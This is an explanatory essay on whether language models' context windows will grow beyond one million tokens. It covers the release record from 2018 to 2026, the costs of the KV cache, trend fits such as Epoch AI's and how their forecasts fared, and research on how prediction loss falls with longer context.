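# Whether language models' context windows will keep growing past one million tokens

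## What a context window is, and the three questions behind the debate

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using what it learned in training months earlier and the text now in its context window. A private contract or last week's emails can affect the answer only if they are in the window.

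Context windows have grown much longer since 2018. OpenAI's GPT-1, released that year, had a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to the blogger Matt Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, had a window of ten million, according to data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field. But in 2026 most of the leading laboratories' models had windows of about one million tokens. AI Central's *The million token models* lists models with windows of that length from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Whether windows will keep growing, and what would drive that growth, is disputed.

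### Tokens and the window

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Common words usually get their own token, and rare words are split into pieces. In Cook's (2025) *The difference between tokens and words*, "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, or four characters. The ratio differs between languages and tokenizers, so two models with the same stated window may hold somewhat different amounts of the same book.

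One million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words of English. Epoch AI equates that to ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel. Google Cloud's *Long context* equates it to eight novels of average length, 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line, or the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes. Willison (2024) reposted a passage in which a member of the team behind NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents, recalled that the window held about 1,500 words in the summer of 2022. By November 2024 it held 1.5 million.

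Pictures use up the space much faster than prose. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens for a screenshot and two screenshots a second, which makes a million tokens last 2,000 seconds, or roughly half an hour of recorded computer work. At the same rate ten billion tokens would cover about eight months. This is why some people regard a million tokens as small: they want a model that remembers a job the way an employee does, and half an hour is not much of a job. (Text and audio alone would need far less. Epoch AI guesses that some 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience.)

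Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which would leave about 872,000 for everything else. In a conversation, every earlier message normally stays in the window, so a long exchange of short messages can fill it too.

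### Attention and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. The model compares each token with the earlier ones and gives each earlier token a weight, which IBM's *What is a context window?* describes as a measure of how relevant one token is to another. In the sentence "Maria put the letter in the drawer and locked it", a model that handles "it" correctly will put much of the weight on "drawer". The model then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this process in each layer before predicting the next token.

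The number of comparisons grows faster than the length of the text. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) explains in *Context rot* that a new token with 1,000 tokens before it needs 1,000 comparisons. A text ten times as long has ten times as many tokens, each with about ten times as many tokens before it on average, so it needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token, the serving system stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each token it has already processed. The model uses the key to judge how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information the token contributes. This store is called the KV cache. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a MatX investor, that the chip has to fetch the cache for the entire preceding text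 to produce a single new token, and that fetching the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic on it. All users share one copy of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), but each conversation needs its own cache.

In 2024 the start-up Magic calculated, in an announcement that Willison quoted, that storing the cache for a context of 100 million tokens on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips per user. Magic was promoting a cheaper method of its own, so it had good reason to pick an unflattering comparison, and Llama 3.1 405B has a window of only about 130,000 tokens. Still, the cache grows in proportion to the text, so the same calculation gives about six chips per user at one million tokens. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a chosen part of the earlier ones, is one way to reduce the burden.

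### Three things that people call scaling

Arguments about longer windows often appeal to "scaling", and people use the word for three quite different relationships.

The best known links a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power spent on training. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The usual unit is the nat, and lower is better: a loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent, on a geometric average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When data and computing power are plentiful, the curve is

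L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and positions) and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A formula of this kind, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a power law. Most of the training runs behind it used the same context length, 1,024 tokens, so the formula has no term for context at all. It may also have limits of its own. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law? (2025)* reports that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the law predicts, and traces this to the fact that only one component of the loss follows a power law.

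A separate relationship links loss to the amount of context. Researchers measure it by giving one model more and more of the preceding text and recording how well it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues reported a power law for this as well, though with contexts of at most 1,024 tokens. There is also a theoretical reason to expect improvement. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the conditional entropy H_n, which is a perfect predictor's remaining uncertainty about the next token when it knows the previous n tokens. H_n cannot rise as n grows, because a perfect predictor can always ignore information that does not help. The paper also proposes that H_n falls as a power law, which it labels a hypothesis about human language. Both statements concern a perfect predictor, and a real model can do worse when it receives more text.

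The remaining use of the word refers to a trend over time, found by plotting the longest windows on the market against their release dates and fitting a curve. Epoch AI's curve rises about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, while Rickard, who looked at OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2023, proposed a rule similar to Moore's law in which the longest windows double about every two years. Rates this far apart suggest that the result depends heavily on which models and years are included. Each point on such a curve is a product that a company decided to build and sell, so the curve describes what the industry has done but includes no mechanism that would make the growth continue.

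The relationships between loss and scale can therefore hold perfectly even if context windows stop growing. As an invented example, suppose that the avoidable part of a model's loss is 0.50 nats with 10,000 tokens of context, and that every tenfold increase in context removes a tenth of what is left. The avoidable loss is then 0.45 nats at 100,000 tokens, about 0.41 at one million and about 0.36 at ten million. Each step also multiplies the KV cache by ten and reduces the loss by slightly less than the one before. If developers decide that the 0.04 nats gained by going from one million to ten million tokens are not worth ten times the memory, they will stay at one million.

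Some formulas do include both training and context, but they don't remove the gap. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes one by Montgomery and colleagues that predicts a model's performance on a task from its training compute and the length of its prompt. The formula lowers the predicted performance when the prompt exceeds the context window. Its user has to supply the window's length, so the formula cannot forecast it. A trend toward longer windows doesn't guarantee lower loss either, because a model can accept more tokens without predicting any better from them.

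### The three questions

The debate about growth past one million tokens mixes up three questions, and people often use evidence about one to answer another.

Whether stated windows will lengthen is a question about what developers will offer, so their announcements will settle it. The answer depends on cost and demand as much as on technical ability. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it offered 200,000 tokens but said, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the models could accept more than a million. Similarly, Google's *What is a long context window?* mentions ten million tokens in internal research on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind held that version back because of its cost. So if developers stop announcing longer windows for a while, that is weak evidence that they can't build them.

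One question is whether longer context will keep improving prediction. The evidence is a curve of loss against context length, which shows whether loss is still falling at one million tokens and beyond. A company's price list isn't evidence on this question, because loss could keep falling for a long way without anyone finding the improvement worth paying for.

Will models be able to use the longer context? That depends on their usable context, the input length up to which a model still performs a given task at a given accuracy. Usable context varies by task. Google Cloud claims better than 99 per cent accuracy when Gemini has to find one piece of information in a long text, but concedes that accuracy is lower when there are several to find. Anthropic likewise warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect developers call context rot.

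A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at using a long context, because loss is an average over all tokens and a reader can guess most words in a document from the sentence or paragraph around them. If a model misses a clause 600 pages back that changes the meaning of a contract, it may mispredict only a handful of tokens. The average loss will barely change, but the model's answer to a lawyer's question that depends on that clause will be wrong.

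An exchange from 2025 shows how easily these questions are confused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July interview that nothing prevented a context length of 100 million words (around 133 million tokens) "today". Lee, who quotes the remark in *Context rot*, accepts that Anthropic could build such a model, perhaps at a stupendous cost, but objects that leading models do not make effective use of the million tokens they already have. Amodei was talking about how long a window a company could build and Lee about what a model can do with one, so both could be right.

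### The main positions

Epoch AI reasons from the recent trend and argues that even growth at a fraction of that pace would soon have large consequences. It names cost and slower research cycles as obstacles, but thinks neither looks insurmountable.

Pope thinks context windows have levelled off because reading the KV cache from memory is slow and expensive, and he sees no good way around that. If he is right, windows will grow about as fast as memory improves.

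Lee suspects that attention is the obstacle, and that models may need a fundamentally different design before they can reason well over much longer contexts. If so, progress depends on a new technique, and extrapolating from past releases can't predict when it will arrive.

Qiu argues that a system should be judged by whether it gets the relevant information to the model in a form the model can use, not by the length of the context window, and that a million tokens of static documentation may add very little. AI Central similarly finds that models on the market now differ more in how well they use their windows than in how long the windows are.

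## The release record from 2018 to 2026

The longest context window on the market grew about 20,000-fold between 2018 and 2025, in ten steps of very unequal size. The table below relies on Rickard for the years to early 2023 and on Epoch AI, whose data begin in May 2023, for most later entries. The date of the first million-token model comes from Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*.

| Date | Model (developer) | Window (tokens) | Multiple of the previous record | Source |
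|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 512 | | Rickard |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 | 2 | Rickard |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | 2 | Rickard |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 4,096 | 2 | Rickard |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,192 | 2 | Rickard |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version (OpenAI) | 32,768 | 4 | Epoch AI, Rickard |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | 3 | Epoch AI |
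| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, preview (Google) | 1,000,000 | 5 | Willison |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2,000,000 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 | 5 | Epoch AI |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a release. Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024 with 128,000 tokens for general use and a million for a limited preview. A day later Google called the million-token window the longest of any large-scale foundation model. But Epoch AI lists no Gemini 1.5 model before 23 May, so the date of the million-token record shifts by three months depending on whether a preview counts. Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720 tokens of input, according to Willison, and its successor accepted 1,048,576, so Google's window grew 34-fold in one generation.

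Developers can make jumps like this because they don't have to train a model on long texts from the beginning. That would be expensive, and long texts are scarce. Rickard notes that most documents in CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages used for training, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Developers more commonly take a finished model and train it a little further on longer inputs. Meta did this when it turned Llama 2, with a window of 4,000 tokens, into Code Llama, with 16,000. Alibaba's Qwen team extended its window from 128,000 tokens to one million in January 2025 with a technique called Dual Chunk Attention, which Willison traces to a February 2024 paper.

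### Rickard's doubling rule

In 2023, Rickard proposed a rule that context windows double about every two years. The rule doesn't match his summary of the record, that OpenAI's windows had doubled every year, on average, for five years. Over a decade, windows would grow 32-fold if they doubled every two years and 1,024-fold if they doubled every year.

Neither rate fits his own figures well. Context windows grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to 4,096 in 2022, which is three doublings in four years, or one every 16 months. In 2023 alone, OpenAI went from 4,096 tokens to 128,000, which is almost five more doublings. From 2018 to 2023, windows doubled about every seven and a half months.

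The yearly version has since matched OpenAI's window size, but only by coincidence. Doubling every year from the company's 128,000 tokens of late 2023 would give 1,024,000 by late 2026, and its flagship at that date, GPT-6 Astra, has a window of 1,050,000. (The two-year version gives about 360,000.) But Willison records that GPT-4.1 already accepted 1,047,576 tokens in April 2025, when yearly doubling would have given about 340,000, and GPT-6 Astra's window is only slightly larger.

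### Epoch AI's fit

Epoch AI used a more careful method and many more models, 123 in all, from Google's PaLM 2-M in May 2023 to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 5 June 2025. It took window lengths from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and release dates from its own database.

It then kept only the models whose windows were among the ten longest at the date of their release. Its published table marks 38 of them. To these it fitted a straight line, with the release date on one axis and the logarithm of the window's length on the other:

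log₁₀ L = a + b·t

Here L is the length in tokens, t is the date in years, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that L grows by a constant factor, 10^b, each year. Epoch AI estimates this factor at 30, which corresponds to a b of about 1.48.

The line accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.76). This is a fairly close fit, but growth in sudden jumps could produce a similar figure, so it isn't evidence that growth was steady. Epoch AI refitted the line to 1,000 random samples of its data to see how much the estimate depended on the particular models, and obtained a 90 per cent confidence interval of 10x to 50x a year.

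If context windows grow by a factor g each year, they double every 365 × log 2 / log g days, which is about 110 days at 10x, 74 days at 30x and 65 days at 50x. The published 30x appears to be rounded, since refitting the line to the 38 marked models gives the same R² of 0.76 and growth of about 26x a year, or a doubling every 78 days.

### Eighteen months later

The fit excludes releases after June 2025, so they can be used to test it. Thirtyfold annual growth for another year and a half, to December 2026, would multiply windows by 30^1.5, or about 164. The next table gives the result for the middle and both ends of the interval, starting from either one million tokens, the window of the last model in the data, or Llama 4 Scout's ten million.

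| Annual growth | Multiple after 18 months | Starting from 1 million tokens | Starting from 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 32 | 32 million | 320 million |
| 30x | 164 | 164 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50x | 354 | 354 million | 3.5 billion |

The leading laboratories released nothing of the kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives one million. AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions that cites Google's documentation, gives 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon and the same for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026. Leviim (2026), writing for the same company and citing xAI's documentation, gives 500,000 for Grok 4.7. xAI's *grok-4.6* gives the same number for that model's predecessor.

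| Developer | Flagship in autumn 2026 | Window (tokens) | Longest earlier window |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 1,047,576 (GPT-4.1, April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 (Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 2,000,000 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024) |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 (Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025) |

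The trend's forecast was therefore far too high. Even the low end of the interval was a 32-fold increase, and none of these four flagships has a longer window than the two million tokens Google offered in May 2024. Some small companies have announced windows of 4 to 100 million tokens, but even 100 million is only ten times Scout's window.

The interval of 10x to 50x expresses the uncertainty in the slope, assuming that growth follows a steady line. It doesn't allow for a change in the trend, and it wasn't a forecast that windows would keep growing. The miss shows that two years of rapid growth were a poor guide to the next eighteen months, but it doesn't reveal an error in Epoch AI's arithmetic.

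Google and xAI have reduced their largest context windows. Google offered two million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro and again with an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. It then advertised two million as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026), but the model still had one million when it reached general availability. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* still lists 1,048,576 tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published in July, both list a window of up to one million.

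xAI's retreat is harder to date. Sim's *xAI models*, a software company's catalogue, lists Grok 4.1 Fast with two million tokens. xAI withdrew that model in May 2026 and redirected requests for it to Grok 4.3, which Leviim lists at one million. In March, Digital Applied's *Grok 4.20 Full Release* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, had also credited Grok 4.20 with two million. Leviim lists it at one million and finds no larger figure on xAI's current pages, so either xAI cut the window or the blog had it wrong. In either case the newest Grok models have half the window of Grok 4.3, and Leviim describes this as a trade for stronger coding and agent performance.

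By the middle of 2026, forecasters no longer expected anything like the earlier growth. In June, FutureSearch gave Gemini 3.5 Pro a 50 per cent chance of having a window of one million tokens, a 46 per cent chance of two million, and a 4 per cent chance of more than three million. At the earlier rate of thirtyfold a year, a window of one million tokens in June 2025 would have grown to 30 million by then. FutureSearch leaned towards one million because the other current Gemini models had that length and Google had fallen short of its promise for 2.5 Pro. AI Toolbox's November list of current Gemini models does not include 3.5 Pro, so the question seems never to have been resolved.

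The number of developers offering million-token windows grew. Google reached that length in 2024, followed by Alibaba with Qwen Turbo in November of that year and by OpenAI and Meta in April 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic opened a million-token window to some customers, five times its previous 200,000. AI Central says that the race ended in early 2026, when five frontier models reached a million tokens in a single quarter, but one of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, dates from April 2025. The convergence took about two years and raised the typical window at a leading laboratory, while the longest window stayed the same.

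### How the choice of years and models changes the slope

The record context window grew about 23-fold a year from GPT-4's 32,768 tokens in June 2023 to Scout's ten million in April 2025. Starting the series four weeks later, with Claude 2's 100,000 tokens, lowers the rate to 14-fold.

The same thing happens with the fitted line. May 2024 is a natural place to split Epoch AI's 38 models, because Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro entered the data on consecutive days that month, with context windows of one million and two million tokens. Each rate below for part of the data comes from fitting the same kind of line to that part.

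| Models and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, 2018 to 2022 | 1.7x |
| Epoch AI's marked models, May 2023 to mid-May 2024 | 14x |
| All of Epoch AI's marked models, May 2023 to April 2025 | 26x (published as 30x) |
| Epoch AI's marked models, late May 2024 to April 2025 | 3.4x |
| The same without Llama 4 Scout | 1.3x |
| OpenAI's longest window, April 2025 to autumn 2026 | 1.0x |

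Oddly, the line through all the models is steeper than the line through either part. The reason is the step between them. Before late May 2024 no model in the data had more than 200,000 tokens, and from then on most had at least a million. A single line has to climb that step as though it were part of a slope, and the result is a rate that describes neither the year before nor the year after. (Whether the step is big enough to count as a discontinuity needs a test of its own.)

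The levelling was already visible in Epoch AI's data before the fit was published, since Llama 4 Scout was the only model after May 2024 to exceed two million tokens. The data after May 2024 include just 13 models, too few for a precise growth rate, and a single product raises the rate from 1.3x to 3.4x.

Epoch AI had so few models in mid-2023 that the first ten qualified automatically, but including them has little effect on the growth rate. Without them, it rises slightly, to about 33x. Some of the ten had short windows, which make the growth look faster. Llama 2, for example, came out a week after Claude 2 with a window one twenty-fifth as long. The long windows of Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, which are also among the ten, offset this effect.

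A more serious problem is that the rule cannot show when growth has stopped. By 5 February 2025 the data contained ten models with windows of a million tokens or more, so later models with exactly a million no longer made the list. Twelve such entries, including the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models, had no effect on the line. If every developer had released only million-token models for the next five years, the method would have added no points and the estimate would have stayed at 30x a year. Only models with windows somewhat longer than a million tokens, such as a two-million-token Grok, could have flattened the line.

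The models are also far from independent. Google made nine of the 13 marked models from late May 2024 onwards, and successive Gemini versions mostly kept the previous version's context window. Random resampling counts each model as separate evidence about the industry, even though several reflect one decision by Google. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 10x to 50x.

Rickard's selection has a different error, since it covers only OpenAI and leaves out Anthropic, which held the record for the second half of 2023. One company's product line gives a cleaner series, but it is weak evidence of the longest window available anywhere.

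### What a stated window measures

All these figures are developers' specifications, and developers don't all define the window in the same way. The 1,050,000 tokens of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, include the response, and OpenAI caps the input at 922,000. Willison gives GPT-4.1's 1,047,576 tokens as input, with up to 32,768 more of output. If he is right, Astra's longest prompt is 12 per cent shorter than the longest GPT-4.1 accepted in April 2025, although its stated window is slightly longer. A difference of 12 per cent is negligible in a trend of 30x a year, but it is larger than all the growth in OpenAI's stated window since GPT-4.1.

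The size of the context window can also depend on how people access the model. People who use Gemini through Google's app get 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest plan and one million on the two more expensive ones, according to AI Toolbox, while developers who pay by the token get the full window. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reports complaints that chats in the app fall well short of the stated million. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the documentation for a robotics model listed a limit of 1,048,576 input tokens but the service rejected anything over 131,072, an eighth as much. These users' reports about particular products don't establish how common such gaps are, but they do show why a specification sheet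 is weaker evidence than a test.

When people run models on their own computers, their hardware and software also limit how much context they can use. The smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen models with million-token windows needs at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory to process a million tokens, and Alibaba warned that accuracy might fall beyond 262,144 tokens unless users ran Alibaba's version of the serving software. When Willison gave this model about 63,000 tokens of code, it described what seemed to be only the last file. Ollama, the program he was using, had passed on no more than its default limit of 2,048 tokens.

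Epoch AI separately tracked usable context, which it defined as the input length at which the best models still reach 80 per cent accuracy on two tests. It found that usable context had grown faster than context windows.

Access and price can also change while the stated length stays the same. When Anthropic introduced its million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, only customers who had bought at least $400 of credit could use it, and input cost twice as much once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic removed the surcharge and gave customers their normal rate limits at every length, as announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which compares that older 200,000-token model with its successors, lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A chart of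 record windows would show none of these changes, because Google had offered a million tokens two years before.

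## How prediction improves as the context lengthens

A language model usually predicts the next token better when it has more of the preceding text, but each extra stretch of text helps less than the one before. Researchers summarise this with a formula:

L(n) = L_∞ + A · n^(−k)

L(n) is the model's loss when it predicts a token from the n tokens before it. L_∞ is the loss that would remain however long the context became, since even a reader who knew every earlier word could not always guess the next one. The other term is the removable loss, which more context reduces. A sets its size, and the exponent k sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows.

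Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.3 and the removable loss is 0.2 nats at 1,000 tokens. Making the context ten times as long multiplies the removable loss by 10^−0.3, or almost exactly one half. That leaves 0.1 nats at 10,000 tokens, 0.05 at 100,000, 0.025 at one million and 0.0125 at ten million. On these numbers, a model with a million tokens of context has gained seven eighths of the improvement available from text beyond the first 1,000 tokens. Under the formula, lengthening the window further would always reduce the loss, but by no more than 0.025 nats in total.

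### Measurements of the curve

Kaplan and colleagues obtained their power law for context by fixing the model's size and plotting loss against each token's position in a 1,024-token text. The model predicts the token at position 500 from the 499 before it, so the plot also shows how loss changes with context length. They suggested that the law may arise because correlations between distant words weaken as a power of the distance, or that it may be a general feature of transformers and the way they are trained.

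Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, provided evidence for the first explanation. They trained transformers on several kinds of data and found a power law plus a constant for language and for video, where they measured the loss frame by frame over 16 frames. Images did not follow it. Their models predicted small images pixel by pixel, and the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. If the transformer alone produced the law, it should have appeared in the images too. (The laws that link loss to model size and computing power, by contrast, kept the same form for every kind of data.)

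Some studies report the loss at one position, and others report the average over all positions up to it. If the formula holds, both have the same exponent, k. The removable part of the average is about 1/(1 − k) times as large, or 1.4 times when k is 0.3, because the average includes early tokens that the model predicted from very little context.

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) tested GPT-J and two versions of GPT-2 with up to 1,023 tokens of context and found that most of the improvement in prediction came between 8 and 256 tokens. This result might have suggested that long contexts were of little use.

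A year later, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended the curve 32-fold. They trained Meta's Llama 2 models on another 400 billion tokens in longer sequences, then fitted the formula separately to each model size, with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, each doubling of context multiplied the removable loss by about 0.7, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. Larger models had larger exponents, which Xiong and colleagues take to mean that they use context more effectively. But a larger exponent also means that a smaller share of the removable loss remains for still longer contexts to remove.

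They got this far only after fixing a fault in Llama 2's position encoding, the scheme by which a model keeps track of where each token is. The fault weakened attention to distant tokens so much that the model couldn't use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back. Even after extensive training on long sequences, it couldn't repeat the first sentence of a longer input. Changing one setting solved the problem. On books, the change reduced perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 6.548 to 6.323, which means the loss fell by about 0.035 nats. That is nearly three times what the illustrative curve gains between one million and ten million tokens. So when a curve flattens, the cause may be a fault in the model rather than a lack of useful information in the text.

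*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three long-context models and found that perplexity fell consistently as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 plots loss up to one million tokens for documents and ten million for code, and the loss is still falling at the end of both curves. But Google was measuring its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements because Google has not released the model's parameters. The result for code also may not apply to prose, since programmers often reuse the same names and functions.

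*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to study English itself, and reports that in many kinds of text the loss keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. This is well short of the lengths above, but it shows that words thousands of characters apart depend on each other. The models learned this long-range structure only gradually during training.

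For some text, longer contexts stop helping much sooner. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, improved with longer contexts up to a point and then levelled off. One would expect this if the context eventually reached back past the start of the story into an unrelated one.

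### Why the loss falls as a power of the context

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Their uncertainty is an estimate of the conditional entropy introduced earlier, and a language model's loss is an upper limit on the same quantity for tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* hypothesises that conditional entropy falls as a power of the context length. If so, the loss of a good enough model should fall in the same way.

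The paper measured the fall by training models on more and more text until their losses at short range stopped changing. The exponent was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and models that aren't transformers all gave similar values on TinyStories, which again suggests that the exponent is a property of the text. Takahira and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.23 by compressing text, mostly news articles. The illustrative exponent of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable choice for short contexts.

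From here the authors derive how loss should fall with the amount of training data. They begin with a simple obstacle: a model can use a token n places back only if it has seen enough text to detect that tokens n places apart are related at all. They find that the strongest correlation between two tokens weakens with distance as n^(−m), with m equal to 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for Wikipedia. Random noise in a correlation estimated from P tokens of training text shrinks as 1/√P. The correlation becomes detectable when it exceeds the noise, so the longest usable distance, n*, grows as

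n* ∝ P^(1/(2m))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss depends mainly on what lies beyond it. Substituting n* into the formula for entropy gives a removable loss that falls as P^(−k/(2m)). The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, and both match the measured loss curves of models trained on different amounts of text. No part of the prediction was fitted to those curves, so this is a fairly strong test.

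The result is rather discouraging for long contexts, because inverting the relation shows that a tenfold increase in usable distance requires 10^(2m) times as much training text, or about 58 times as much for TinyStories and 76 times for Wikipedia. But the paper tests the theory only at distances of a few tens of tokens and leaves open whether it applies to windows of more than 100,000 tokens. The paper also notes that a model might be able to learn long-range structure before correlations between pairs of tokens become detectable, as some networks do on artificial data.

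Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a different approach to reach a similar conclusion in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*. They find that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length, beyond which more context makes prediction worse unless the training set also grows. The TinyStories experiment above hints at the reason. As the context lengthened, the model's loss fell much more on its training text than on text it hadn't seen. A longer context gives a model more real patterns to find, but also more accidental ones to memorise.

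Other researchers measure the mutual information between two stretches of text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) notes that distant parts of a text share mutual information, which implies long-range dependencies. *L²M* (2025) distinguishes the information shared by two single tokens from the information shared by two adjacent blocks. The information shared by adjacent blocks grows as a power of their length, according to estimates made with language models. This agrees with a conjecture that goes back to Hilberg in 1990.

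This growth and the falling loss are closely related. If the entropy of the next token falls as n^(−k), then the information that one block of ℓ tokens carries about the next block of the same length grows as

I(ℓ) ∝ ℓ^(1−k)

With k at 0.3, blocks ten times as long share about five times as much information. The total keeps growing, so a longer context always adds something, but the amount per token halves with each tenfold increase in length, as in the example at the start of the section. Looking only at pairs of tokens can mislead, because two words a hundred pages apart may carry almost no information about each other even when the hundred pages as a whole make what follows much easier to predict, by establishing who the characters are, what the contract has defined, or how the author writes.

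*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes that a model gradually works out the "effective grammar" that produced the text it is reading, and that the slow decline in loss at long range reflects its remaining uncertainty about that grammar. The theory agrees with the losses of four models with one to eight billion parameters on web text, particularly at long contexts.

### Why a good fit can still give a poor extrapolation

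A fit that ends at 32,768 tokens has to be extended 30-fold to reach one million tokens and 300-fold to reach ten million. Small errors in the fit matter a lot that far out, because a change in the constant can offset a change in the exponent. The table compares two invented curves. The first adds a constant of 1.5 nats to the example from the start of the section. The second has a higher constant and a steeper exponent, close to the one Xiong and colleagues found for their largest model.

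| Context (tokens) | Loss with k = 0.3 and L_∞ = 1.500 | Loss with k = 0.5 and L_∞ = 1.543 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.700 | 1.700 |
| 10,000 | 1.600 | 1.593 |
| 32,000 | 1.571 | 1.571 |
| 100,000 | 1.550 | 1.559 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.525 | 1.548 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.513 | 1.545 |

The two curves never differ by more than about 0.01 nats between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. But extending the context from one million to ten million tokens improves prediction almost four times as much on the first curve as on the second.

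Telling the two curves apart requires precise data. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* reports noise of about ±0.02 bits per character in its measurements at long contexts. At four characters to a token, that is about 0.055 nats per token, or five times the largest difference between the curves in the measured range. Researchers can reduce the noise by testing the same tokens with short and long contexts, but they still need many very long texts.

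An older doubt concerns the power law itself. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly as the context grows. The power law that researchers observe could therefore be a true long-run property of language or just the curve's shape over the lengths they have been able to test.

### The shortage of very long texts

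A million tokens is already longer than almost any single book, so there are few natural documents beyond that length to which the formula could apply. Most text comes in documents shorter than even 4,000 tokens. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) reports that about 30 per cent of the data in SlimPajama, a public training set, is above that length. It also reports that this natural mixture wasn't enough to teach a model to use long contexts, and that the share of long sequences had to be increased.

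Another remedy is to manufacture long documents. *NExtLong* (2025) describes a method that cuts a document into chunks and places distracting passages between them, so the model has to look past those passages to find the chunk that helps. This is useful training, but it can't show how much information natural text carries over a million tokens, because the researchers decided where the useful information would go.

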